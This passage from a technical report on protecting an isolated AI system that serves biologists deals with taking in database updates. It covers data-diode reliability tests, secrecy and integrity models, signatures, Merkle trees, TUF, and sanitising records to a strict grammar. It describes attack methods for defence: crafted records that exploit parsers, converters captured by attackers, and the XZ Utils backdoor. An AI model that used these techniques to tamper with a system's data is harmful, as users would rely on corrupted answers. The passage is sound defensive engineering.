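Diode vendors do not publish reliability figures, so it was hard to find out how often packets are lost and why. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) measured the reliability of a diode they had built from about $70 of parts. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

Their hardware was two converters that link copper network cable to fibre, plus a fibre splitter. The splitter sends the sender's light both to the receiver and back to the sender's own sensor, and this loop replaces Stevens's third transceiver. They covered the receiver's unused light source with electrical tape. An ordinary cable also joined the two computers to let the sender control the tests, so the experiment measured transfer and not isolation.

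For each combination of settings, researchers sent one gigabit of random data 10,000 times and compared checksums. On Linux, 99.99% of lost packets disappeared because the receiving program was too slow to empty the buffer where packets wait. By default that buffer holds 213 kilobytes, which a full one-gigabit link fills in 1.7 milliseconds. Packets are lost if the program pauses for longer than that to write to disk. The fibre almost never caused losses. The remaining losses came to about one packet in 50 million, and they also clustered.

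| Program and setting on Linux | Transfers that succeeded | Seconds per gigabit | 4 terabytes at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection | 93.89% | 2.07 | 18 hours |
| lidi, 2% repair data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 | 10 hours |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 | 14 hours |
| pydiode, everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 | 21 hours |
| Minimal test program, no protection, 500 megabits per second | 100% | 2.45 | 22 hours |
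| UDPcast, 25% repair data, 750 megabits per second | 100% | 3.98 | 35 hours |

The last column is extrapolated and is somewhat too high because each short trial includes time to start and stop. Story and den Besten wrote pydiode and the minimal program, and the other three already existed.

The erasure codes needed far more repair data than they would if packets were lost independently. The program lidi, from the French cyber security agency, works in blocks of about 500 packets, so its default of 2% adds about 10 repair packets per block. The transfers that failed at this setting had lost a median of 57 packets. If most of those fell in one block, the code could not have recovered them. With 50% repair data, every transfer succeeded, and lidi was still the fastest reliable option.

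Sending each packet twice also worked, because pydiode sends 100 packets before repeating them, which leaves a gap between the copies. That gap may be slightly too short. In one of the rare trials with unexplained losses, 109 packets were lost close together, and a consecutive run of that length would lose both copies of some packets. Sending the whole update, then sending it again, would put hours between the copies.

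Stevens had recommended slowing the sender if the receiver could not keep up, but this sometimes made things worse. When a single thread both read packets and wrote them out, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.6% at full speed. A separate thread for writing removed the problem. A larger buffer also helped, but on Linux it needs administrator rights. Story and den Besten mostly avoided using those rights because they wanted results that also apply to phones. An isolated site controls its own machines, so it can enlarge the buffer.

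A success rate of 100% over 10,000 trials does not establish that an update of this size would arrive without errors. Each trial sent one gigabit, so the trials for each setting moved 1.25 terabytes, less than a third of the example update. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. The update contains 32,000 gigabits, so a site might see up to about ten failures per delivery. The site therefore needs a hash for each part, taken from the manifest, and a second pass scheduled in advance. Sustained sending also exposed faults that short trials did not. The team's Mac minis crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours, apparently because of a bug in Apple's operating system.

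The receiving program parses everything the sender transmits, so its size matters as well as its speed. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of Python in pydiode, 7,709 lines of C in UDPcast and 3,592 lines of Rust in lidi, which also depends on 887,355 lines of other people's code. Pydiode relies on the Python interpreter, which is also a large program, so its size advantage is smaller than it appears.

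### Updates by satellite

Srinivasan and Vasu's March 2026 proposal replaces the fibre with a broadcast. Their prototype terminal has no network card. Its satellite receiver has no transmitter on the frequency it receives, and a local chip runs a language model of about two billion parameters. One transmission can serve any number of terminals across a continent, and a new terminal needs only power and an antenna.

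Large updates are slow to send this way. Srinivasan and Vasu give a typical rate of 20 to 100 megabits per second. At 50, a one-gigabyte model arrives in under three minutes, but the 4-terabyte update takes 7.4 days, or about two weeks if the broadcaster sends everything twice. The design suits small, frequent updates to many sites much better than large ones to a single site. It also slows the response to emergencies. A terminal cannot check whether a key has been revoked, so it keeps accepting a stolen one until the next broadcast reaches it.

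Srinivasan and Vasu, who have applied for a patent on parts of the design, offer a proof that no remote attacker can compromise the terminal. The proof depends heavily on its definitions. It counts attackers as remote only when they use ordinary networks, so someone with a powerful radio transmitter is a physical attacker even from far away. The proof also assumes that the terminal verifies a signature on all incoming data before processing any of it. Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge that without this step a broadcast could carry buffer overflows or decompression bombs.

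Checking signatures first keeps out a stranger's transmissions but not a crafted record in a public database, because the operator would sign that record along with the rest. The proof assumes the operator is trusted and leaves this case to supply-chain security. It also does not cover bugs in the terminal's software, and the prototype runs its model on llama.cpp, whose file loader had the repeated overflows described earlier.

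### Which way the protection points

Two models from the 1970s explain what a one-way link can guarantee. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrecy. A program may not read data more secret than its own level or write to a less secret level, so information flows only towards greater secrecy. Kenneth Biba's model reverses these rules to protect integrity, meaning that data is correct and nobody has tampered with it. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

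Give each system a secrecy level *c* and an integrity level *i*. Data may flow from A to B under both models only if

*c*(A) ≤ *c*(B) and *i*(A) ≥ *i*(B).

A public protein database has low secrecy and low integrity, since anyone can contribute to it. An isolated AI system has high secrecy, because of its weights and its users' questions, and high integrity, because people act on its answers. An update going in meets the secrecy condition but violates the integrity condition, because it brings low-integrity data into a high-integrity system. Data coming out meets the integrity condition but violates the secrecy one. Strictly applied, the two models together forbid any link between these systems, even a one-way link through a diode.

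An inward diode enforces the Bell-LaPadula half. Story and den Besten conclude that if nothing can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken it over. This strong guarantee covers a whole system only if the diode is the only connection, and an isolated AI system also gives answers to its users. The diode does not enforce the Biba half, because a crafted record arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. The site has to make the data trustworthy enough to meet the integrity condition by some other means, which is the purpose of the staging area.

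Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same position in *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, its guidance for industrial control networks, which states that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". NCSC does not accept a diode followed by software parsers as a cross-domain system (equipment and rules for moving data between networks with different levels of trust). It expects hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content, so that a malformed file never reaches the software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) likewise advises that cross-domain security requires more than installing a diode.

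NCSC recommends diodes for bringing data that is hard to inspect, such as recorded network traffic, into an isolated monitoring system. This trade-off is reasonable if the main concern is a leak, but harder to justify for the example system, where a takeover could change the answers biologists rely on.

An inward diode still makes a takeover harder to exploit. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, explains that an attacker can't easily use one path both to launch an attack and to remove stolen information. Malicious code behind the diode can receive new instructions in later deliveries but cannot send out what it has found. GCSB also advises agencies to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, since a sudden change may indicate an attack. Volume monitoring would detect an unexpected extra terabyte, but it would miss one crafted record among a billion.

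An outward diode gives the opposite protection by letting data leave but not enter. The OPAL reactor's control system sends measurements through one to a separate network, where researchers use them to correct their experiments, and nothing on that network can change a reactor setting through the link. Gleeson and Donovan also showed that an attacker who smuggles in another input, such as the pair's disguised keyboard, can use the outward diode to complete a two-way connection. An inward diode on an isolated AI system already gives the attacker an input, so adding a second diode for outgoing data completes the connection. NCSC calls a diode in each direction an anti-pattern, meaning a design to avoid, when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted content and manages both flows.

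### What vendors claim

Much diode marketing comes from industrial control, where the diode usually points outward, and the claims are often right for that case. Arbit writes that when diodes carry all of a network's outgoing data, a hostile network cannot pass malware back to it. That follows from Biba's model as long as nothing enters by another route. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* makes a similar claim for industrial networks. Neither claim applies to an isolated AI system that takes in updates, because the untrusted side is sending the data.

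Everfox's product page *Data Diode* says "the laws of physics" keep networks safe from attacks and malware, without specifying a direction. A one-way link blocks return traffic because it has no fibre to carry it. This doesn't protect against a crafted record, which travels in the permitted direction. The same page advertises a two-way configuration.

The Fort Fox diode has passed evaluation at EAL7+, above the top standard level of the international Common Criteria scheme. The document that defines the evaluation (Fox Crypto, 2023) describes the product as a network that lets data travel in only one direction. The certificate is good evidence of that property, but not of what the data contains.

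Owl Cyber Defense's *The National Cyber Strategy* recommends diodes for backups and says ransomware cannot encrypt or delete the stored copies from the network side. An attacker on the sending network cannot log in to the store, but the store accepts whatever arrives. If its software replaces yesterday's copy with today's, ransomware can encrypt the original, and the normal backup will then overwrite the good copy. A site that keeps old databases behind a diode needs receiving software that never overwrites them.

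NCC Group describes a network joined by its diode as more secure than an air gap. This is plausible if the alternative is USB drives that travel back and forth, because the diode removes the drive's controller and the easiest way to carry data out. The diode has little advantage over write-once discs in a read-only reader. Both prevent data from leaving by the route it came in, but discs arrive only when somebody loads them, whereas a diode accepts traffic from the outside network for as long as staff leave it on. For the example update, staff would have to either change 40 discs over two or three days or defend a network receiver.

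## Proving where an update came from

A data diode transmits data regardless of who supplied it, and a courier can unknowingly deliver the wrong drive. Before other software reads the records, staff need to confirm who prepared the update and that nobody has altered it since.

### Hashes, signatures and the manifest

A cryptographic hash function reduces data of any length to a short value (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter of one protein produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build different data with the same hash. Staff who have the right hash can check all 4 terabytes against it. But an attacker who replaces the data can also compute a new hash, so the site has to obtain the hash by a route the attacker doesn't control.

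With a digital signature, the site needs such a route only once. The supplier generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to its customers. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Staff could collect the public key in person. Uptane, a standard for securing software updates to cars, suggests telephone calls or certified mail.

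The supplier signs the manifest, so one signature protects every file whose hash the manifest lists. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that manifests for training data also record each source's exact version, its origin and any processing. For a reference database, these entries would help staff trace a bad record to the archive it came from.

### Checking each block on arrival

A Merkle tree lets staff detect and locate damage before they have read all 4 terabytes of the update. If the manifest held a single hash of the whole update, staff would learn only whether something was wrong, and only after reading everything.

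The supplier cuts the update into one million blocks of 4 megabytes, each holding 1,000 records, and hashes each block. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The supplier then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half a million. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains, and signs the root. A million leaves need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

To check a block, the receiver hashes it, joins the result to the neighbouring leaf's hash, and hashes the pair. It repeats this with one supplied hash at each level and compares the final result with the signed root. The proof sent with each block is therefore 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Together, the proofs add 640 megabytes, or 0.016% of the update. The software must also hash leaves and pairs differently, usually by adding a different first byte, so that an attacker can't pass off a pair of hashes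 as a block of data.

A signed list of all million hashes would be only 32 megabytes and would work as well as the tree on a carried disk. The tree is more useful over a diode, where the receiver can't request a missing piece of the list, because each block comes with its own proof and can be checked in any order. Proofs for single records would add 24% to the size of the data, since a billion leaves need 30 levels and each 4,000-byte record would therefore need a 960-byte proof.

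Since one signature covers everything, its size and speed hardly matter, so the supplier can choose a very conservative scheme. Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of these systems to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase. An isolated system with fixed software would likewise be unable to change schemes if its signature checker supports only one.

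One candidate is SLH-DSA, whose security rests on hash functions, as the Merkle tree's does. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that SLH-DSA is unaffected by the theoretical attack Anthropic published in November on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, another new signature standard. The attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA itself. Cloudflare's Japanese-language *より良いポスト量子署名アルゴリズムが待っている理由* lists signature sizes of 7,856 bytes for one version of SLH-DSA and 64 bytes for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme. The extra bytes are a burden for a busy website but trivial for a 4-terabyte update. The supplier could also sign with two unrelated schemes and have the site require both signatures.

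### Old updates and missing ones

An attacker who kept last year's drive could deliver it again, and every hash and signature would still match. This matters most for lists of software flaws, which go out of date fastest.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification designed to prevent this. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF is meant for software downloads, but it doesn't depend on what the files contain, so a database supplier can use it too. It divides signing among four roles.

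| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Appoint new keys and approve anything |
| Targets | The sizes and hashes of the files | Approve false files, but only with the snapshot and timestamp keys as well |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current file lists | With the timestamp key, combine lists that the supplier never released together |
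| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Present an old release as current until its other signatures expire |

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine because software uses it so often. TUF's designers advise keeping the keys for the other three roles offline.

The receiver stores the version numbers it last accepted and rejects anything lower, which prevents an attacker from replaying an older release. It also rejects signed lists that have expired, so an attacker can't keep presenting the same old release as current. It never reads more bytes than the signed size, so an endless file can't fill the disk.

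TUF's regular re-signing helps the receiver notice that a delivery is missing, but it can't make the delivery arrive. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls re-signing the most controversial part of the design because the threat is so narrow. If a yearly protein database doesn't arrive, staff will notice without re-signing. It is more useful for daily lists sent through a diode, where nobody is waiting for a courier and a missing list is easier to overlook.

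Each role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, called a threshold. Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys*, a guide from a maker of embedded computers, describes an example with five root keys, four of which must sign. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least four is 0.003%. But if each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, the supplier has a 2.3% chance of losing two or more and being unable to sign. A threshold of three makes both risks about 0.12%. Assuming independence may understate the risk, since a flaw in one model of key-storage device could expose all five keys, so they need different hardware as well as different holders.

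To replace root keys, the supplier signs the new key list with both the old and new keys. A receiver that has missed several replacements must work through them in order, so a delivery to an isolated system must include every key list issued since the last one the system accepted. A thief who has enough root keys to meet the signing threshold can also issue key lists, and staff must then obtain new keys by some other route.

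### Expiry without an outside clock

The receiver can check whether a signature has expired only against its own clock. Uptane warns that a clock set too far ahead makes valid updates look expired, while one set too far behind lets an attacker reuse old ones. Normal drift is harmless because a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about ten minutes a year, and expiry periods last for weeks or months. A dead battery that resets the clock to its factory date can do more damage, as can a person with permission to change the time.

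If every manifest includes its signing date, an isolated machine can work out the earliest possible current date without contacting anyone, because it can't be earlier than the latest signing date the machine has verified. Uptane similarly requires that a car not accept an earlier time than one it has already seen. Staff can also compare the machine's clock with their own watches before each import. GPS is a poor substitute because attackers can fake the civilian signal.

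Release numbers should be the main defence against replays because checking them doesn't require a clock. However, the receiver must store the last accepted number reliably. If staff restore the receiver from a backup, that number reverts to an older value, and the receiver will accept updates it would have rejected before the restore. Comparing the stored number with a copy in a paper log would reveal this.

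Toradex suggests expiry periods of perhaps 30 days for files sent online, much longer ones for offline updates, and one to three years for the root key list. A long period allows for shipping and inspection but gives an attacker more time to replay the update. The site can accept a shorter period if it checks the date once, when the update reaches the staging area, and then relies on its own record that the update arrived in time. The Update Framework likewise uses the time at which the process started, so that a signature can't expire halfway through.

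### What suppliers and databases sign today

AI developers now have a common format for signing models and their accompanying files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash. The bundle can include datasets. The publisher can sign with a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online accounts. An isolated system would do best with a bare key because it leaves the least to parse. The format has no expiry date or release number, so a supplier would have to add TUF's protections separately.

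The early adopters of model signing were companies that publish or host models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* dates the signing of all the company's own models in its NGC catalogue to March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, which automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but anyone who steals an uploader's password can also have models signed under that identity. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out levels of adoption, with NVIDIA as its example.

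Large scientific databases generally publish checksums. UniProt lists MD5 checksums for its release files, and NCBI puts an MD5 file beside each of its ready-made BLAST search databases. The US government's database of software flaws provides SHA-256 hashes. None of the three appears to sign its bulk releases routinely. A checksum on the same server as the data reveals a damaged download, but an intruder on that server can replace both. MD5 is also weak because researchers have been able since 2004 to make two different files with the same MD5 value.

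The supplier in the example therefore signs data that it probably received unsigned, and its signature cannot show what happened to the data before the download. It can reduce this gap by fetching the same release from several mirrors, over different networks and on different days, and comparing the hashes. This would expose tampering with one mirror or one connection, but not a change that someone made before the mirrors copied the release.

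A thief with the supplier's key could also sign a special version for a single customer. A public transparency log makes this hard to hide. The log is an append-only Merkle tree in which each signature is a leaf. The customer accepts only signatures that come with a proof of inclusion, while the supplier watches the log for signatures it did not make. The Kaggle trial recorded every signing event in Sigstore's log, according to OpenSSF. An isolated system can't query a log, but the supplier can put the proof on the drive. The protection fails if nobody watches the log, or if a dishonest operator gives the site a different tree from everyone else's. Staff can detect the second problem by comparing the log's root with a copy from another source.

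### Sending only the changes

A differential update contains only what has changed since the last delivery. If 1% of the example's records change, the supplier sends 10 million records, or 40 gigabytes, and staff can spend a hundred times as long examining each one. The saving depends heavily on the collection. It would be much smaller for Swiss-Prot, where 88% of entries had revised annotation.

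The supplier has to send changed records rather than changed blocks. If 1% of the records change and the changes are scattered at random, the chance that a block of 1,000 records contains no changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Only about 43 of the million blocks would stay the same.

Applying the changes requires another parser, and this one has permission to rewrite the database. General-purpose patch files consist largely of instructions to copy a certain number of bytes from one position and insert others, and an attacker can falsify these lengths. The patching program bspatch had a flaw (CVE-2014-9862) that let a patch with a falsified length overflow a buffer and run an attacker's code.

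A safer format allows only three operations on whole records: add, replace and delete. Staff can apply the changes to a copy in the staging area, then compute the Merkle root of the finished database and compare it with the root the supplier signed. Uptane has an option for differential updates in which the manufacturer signs information about both the change file and the method for applying it. Even so, a crafted record that passed an earlier, weaker check stays in the database unless staff occasionally recheck the whole collection.

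### Harmful data with a genuine signature

A signature proves that someone with the private key approved certain bytes, but not that those bytes are harmless. Uptane explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope.

The best-known recent example is XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years submitting useful work and became a maintainer, with authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that contained a backdoor but had valid signatures, made with the maintainer's own key. The malicious code was hidden in binary files that looked like test data for the decompressor, and a build script extracted it. On affected systems, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

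The backdoor reached test versions of several Linux distributions. On 29 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it after investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. Checking signatures would not have revealed the backdoor, because the release containing it was signed. Comparing the release with the project's public source code could have raised suspicion earlier, because one of the build scripts differed, although the test files were in both.

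An attacker can place a record in a public sequence archive without spending two years gaining trust, because GenBank and its European and Japanese partners accept sequences and annotation from outside researchers. The three archives exchange their records daily, and UniProt obtains most of its unreviewed proteins by automatically translating genes from them. The archives check submissions, but only for scientific mistakes such as contamination or genes that don't translate properly, and many of these mistakes still get through. A crafted record that passes can travel from GenBank to UniProt to the supplier, who signs it as one of a billion records in the release. Every mirror will then hold the same record, because it is a genuine part of the release.

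Signatures still make this attacker's job harder. A submitter controls the letters of a sequence and some of the text around it, but the supplier's software writes the headers, lengths and compressed blocks. As long as the supplier and its key are secure, a submitter can't directly put a false length field in the file. The attack has to work through the content of a record, survive each archive's reformatting, and remain in public view, where other users may notice it.

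### The first program to read the update

The signature checker processes bytes before anyone knows who sent them, so anyone who can get a drive into the building or transmit on the link can attack it. If the decompressor or virus scanner runs before it, they can attack that too. The checker should therefore run first and be as small as possible. The supplier should compress the data before computing the hashes, so the receiver can verify the compressed blocks without decompressing them.

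Signature checkers are often more complicated than they need to be. Certificates have nested fields and lengths, and the zero-byte trick described earlier fooled programs that read them. The example format in The Update Framework (TUF) also creates unnecessary risk. It stores its lists as JSON, a text format with nested fields, and the signature covers a standardised version of that text, so a receiver generally has to parse the JSON and write it out again before it can check who signed it. TUF lets implementers choose another format, and an isolated site should do so.

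For the example update, a 56-byte header would be enough: 32 bytes for the Merkle root and 8 each for the release number, expiry date and total size. A fixed number of fixed-length signatures would follow. The checker would read the header and signatures, verify the signatures on the raw header, and only then interpret the header's numbers. It would then read each 4-megabyte block with its position and 640-byte proof, and discard any block that failed. The format has no names, optional fields or variable lengths for an attacker to manipulate. It lacks TUF's separate roles, but the supplier can still require signatures from several keys.

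Apart from the cryptographic routines, this program might need only a few hundred lines of code, so engineers could examine every path or prove the code correct. If the update arrives on a disk, the disk's firmware and the computer's disk driver still run before the program does. The file-system driver does not have to run first if the supplier writes the header and blocks as one continuous run of bytes.

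## Converting data to a simple format and checking it

An update with a valid signature may still contain a crafted record, and a virus scan will miss a new exploit. Staff can protect the isolated system without recognising the attack if they rebuild every record in a very simple format and let nothing else through. Engineers call this process sanitisation.

### Two machines with a link between them

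Britain's NCSC described the standard design in its pattern for safely importing data. Vendors such as Glasswall call the approach "transform and verify" (*Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*). The design divides the work between two machines. The converter opens the supplier's files, extracts the content the site wants and writes it out in a simple format. A data diode carries the result to the checker, which checks every byte against a short set of rules and passes on only data that satisfies them.

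Some rules are syntactic and concern structure, such as which characters a field may contain and how long it may be. Others are semantic and concern whether a well-formed value makes sense. For example, a release date in the year 9999 has the right structure but is obviously wrong.

The converter must parse every format the supplier uses, including the compressed data and length fields that cause many parser flaws. Designers therefore assume that an attacker can take over the converter. In 2021 attackers broke into servers running GitLab, which stores program code, by uploading crafted images. GitLab passed each image to ExifTool to strip out unwanted metadata, and the crafted images made ExifTool run the attackers' commands.

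Flaws of this kind have also become much easier to find. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found one in Ghostscript, a program that many document converters rely on. The model found a fix in the code's change history and looked for places that needed the same fix but lacked it. According to Anthropic, it then quickly built a file that crashes Ghostscript. A crash falls far short of a takeover, but that model came out in February 2026 and newer ones are considerably stronger.

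An attacker who controls the converter can send any bytes across the link but receives no reply. The checker must withstand whatever arrives, because it connects to the isolated system with no further barrier between them. Only a very small program can realistically do this, so the converter must produce a very simple format.

The Linux kernel contains a checker with a much harder job, the eBPF verifier. Users can load small eBPF programs into the kernel only after this verifier, which has more than 20,000 lines of code, has accepted them as safe. Experts have studied it for years, yet Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers have just found another previously unknown bug in it.

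Putting the checker behind the diode also makes its rejections informative. A working converter writes only valid records, so a single invalid one means that the converter has a bug or that someone has taken it over. The site should stop the transfer and rebuild the converter from a clean copy. An attacker could use this policy to delay updates by planting a record that makes the converter produce bad output. The site can prevent most of these false alarms by running a second copy of the rules on the converter's side to discard such records before they cross the diode.

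### A captured converter can rewrite the data

The checker cannot detect a valid record that differs from the one the supplier sent. Malicious code in the converter can change "toxic" to "harmless" in an annotation, or swap two sequences, and the output will still satisfy every rule. The supplier's signature can no longer be used to detect such changes, because it covers the original bytes and the converter has written new ones.

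One remedy is for the supplier to convert the data and sign the result. The site then verifies the signature and checks that the same bytes follow the rules, so it needs no converter of its own. An attacker would have to take over the supplier's converter instead. The supplier would sign the altered records, but its other customers would receive them too and might notice.

If the supplier won't do this, the site can run two converters, written by different teams, on separate machines and compare their output. This works only if the simple format allows exactly one way to write each record, because otherwise two uncompromised converters could produce different bytes from the same data. Staff can then compare a hash of each 1,000-record block, and a mismatch shows which block contains the difference. An attacker would need crafted data that takes over both converters and makes them produce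 the same false output.

### British, American and Australian guidance

NCSC is retiring its import pattern. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture*, published in May 2026, rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. NCSC wrote it for organisations whose attackers can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several together, and an isolated AI system is likely to face attackers of this kind.

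Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that NCSC now treats the whole route as a pipeline of functions, each of which adds confidence in the data as it moves between zones of trust. New cross-domain patterns will gradually replace the old import and export patterns. For new designs, the guidance largely replaces NCSC's earlier security principles, but NCSC will keep using those principles in its assurance scheme for some time.

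According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, each of those 13 principles described a protection against one type of attack, and buyers were to assess a product against all of them for its particular use. Vendors built their marketing around the list. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) covers each principle in turn. A buyer in 2026 can still learn from such a document what a product does, but should not take a match with the old list as evidence that the whole route is sound.

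The change affects how transform-then-verify is presented more than how it works. NCSC still recommends hardware checks of untrusted content for industrial networks. A pipeline also covers things a two-box diagram leaves out, such as who may change the rules and what happens to the records after checking.

The American approach puts more weight on repetition. Raise the Bar, a programme that the NSA started in 2018, sets requirements for equipment that connects classified US networks to others. Its best-known rule, RAIN, requires filters to be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. A site that could rely on one excellent checker under the British pattern would need at least two that share no code, with every record passing through both. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes how vendors do this for fixed-format data, using a line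 of filters that each perform one isolated task and pass the data on.

Two checkers are probably better than one, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Individual versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points. A short, plain grammar has fewer such points, although two teams given the same wrong rule will both enforce it.

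Australian guidance stresses that equipment can't solve problems of staffing and procedure. Australian government rules require data that people carry in by hand to be scanned for malicious and active content. Data that fails goes into quarantine until a reviewer decides whether to release it. This is sensible for office documents, where most failures are innocent, but in the example update it would be a mistake to let a reviewer release a record that the checker rejected. Losing one protein out of a billion would make almost no difference, and the reviewer would have to open the most suspicious record in the delivery to judge it.

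### Tools that rebuild documents

Protein records are easier to simplify than the PDF and Word files a site receives when it imports research papers or company reports. Many organisations clean these files with content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) tools, which take a document apart, keep only the kinds of content on an approved list, and build a new document from them. This removes all macros, scripts and attached files, so the tool does not have to detect which ones are harmful.

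Most of these tools return the same type of file they received. Office staff want this because they need Word documents they can edit, but it makes the output very hard to check. A program behind the diode would have to parse Word's format to verify the file, which would leave it as exposed as the converter. Everfox acknowledges that a defence which examines PDFs in detail may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it. The company offers its CDR product as the answer, but any tool that rebuilds a PDF must first parse the original, so it could have the same kind of flaw. The design is safer only when the tool runs in front of the link and its output is simple enough to check.

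Most published success rates come from the products' own vendors. SE Labs, a British testing company, gave OPSWAT's Deep CDR a perfect score for neutralising malicious files and for keeping legitimate ones usable. This is decent evidence that the tool works against ordinary attacks, since a tool that removes every macro will stop all macro viruses, old or new. It is much weaker evidence that the tool would stop an attacker who has studied it and aims a malformed document at its parser.

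Dangerzone, a free tool from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, turns each page of a document into a picture. It opens the document in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access, and sends out only the colours of the pixels. A separate program then makes a new PDF from them. The pixel data is trivial to check, because any value from 0 to 255 is a valid colour and the page's width and height determine how much data there should be. The security firm Include Security audited Dangerzone in 2023 and reported only low-severity problems.

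Converting documents to pixels makes them much larger. A letter-sized page at 150 dots per inch has 2.1 million pixels and takes up 6.3 megabytes at three bytes per pixel, about 2,000 times as much as the 3,000 characters of text it might hold. The example update would grow to about 8,000 terabytes, and the site would then need character recognition to recover the text. Pixels suit a few thousand reports with important diagrams, but if only the words matter to the language model's task, plain text is smaller and just as easy to check.

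### A grammar for one record

The simple format for the example update can put each record on a single line, with tabs between the fields. Its complete grammar is four lines long:

```
record   = header sequence TAB text LINE-END
header   = "P1" TAB (10 digits) TAB
sequence = 1 to 2,000 letters from ACDEFGHIKLMNPQRSTVWYX
text     = 0 to 7,500 characters with codes 32 to 126
```

The header is always 14 bytes long and holds a format version and the record's number. The sequence may use the letters for the twenty standard amino acids, plus X for an unknown one. Character codes 32 to 126 cover the space, unaccented letters, digits and ordinary punctuation. They exclude tabs and line ends, so neither can occur inside the text and the end of each field is always clear. The format has no length fields for an attacker to falsify. The limits add up to a maximum of 9,516 bytes per record, so every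 later program can reserve that much space in advance.

Another rule requires each record's number to be higher than the previous record's. This prevents an attacker from including two records with the same number in the hope that one program will keep the first and another the second.

In these examples, an arrow stands for a tab and a bent arrow for the end of the line. Real records would be much longer.

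```
P1→0000000001→MKTAYIAKQR→Small protein from a soil bacterium.↵
P1→0000000002→6000MKTAYIAKQR→Small protein from a soil bacterium.↵
P1→0000000003→MKTAYIAKQR→Harmless.→Highly toxic.↵
```

The checker accepts the first record. It rejects the second at byte 15 because a sequence can't contain digits. A faulty converter has copied an old length field along with the letters. It rejects the third record, which has two annotations, at byte 35, where a second tab appears inside the text.

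The grammar also rejects some genuine data. Titin, a human muscle protein, has more than 34,000 amino acids, so the limit of 2,000 excludes it and other long proteins that biologists want. Raising the limit for everyone would force every later program to handle very long sequences. The site could instead send long proteins in a separate file with its own limit and index.

Simplifying text can also corrupt it. The converter has to spell out the Greek letter in "β-galactosidase", which is harmless. But if it drops the superscript formatting from "10⁶ cells", the result is "106 cells", which is more than 9,000 times too small and will still pass the checker. Converting a sample of records and having biologists compare them with the originals should reveal such mistakes before the first real import.

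### What the free-text field lets through

A sequence is hard to abuse because its alphabet is small. The text field can hold up to 7,500 characters from a set of 95, which is enough to encode about 6 kilobytes of arbitrary data. The working exploit in the DNA experiment took 43 bytes. Encoded code is harmless as long as no program decodes it, and whether one does depends entirely on the software that handles the data after the checker.

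Some text is dangerous without any decoding, even though it consists of ordinary characters. If an annotation contains a quotation mark followed by a database command, a badly written loader that pastes the annotation into its own command will execute it. A spreadsheet may treat text that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and a web page that displays the annotation may run a script inside it. Banning quotation marks, equals signs and angle brackets would damage many legitimate annotations, since biologists write about 5'-ends and p-values. It is better to fix the programs. A loader can pass the text to the database as a separate value, which the database never interprets as a command.

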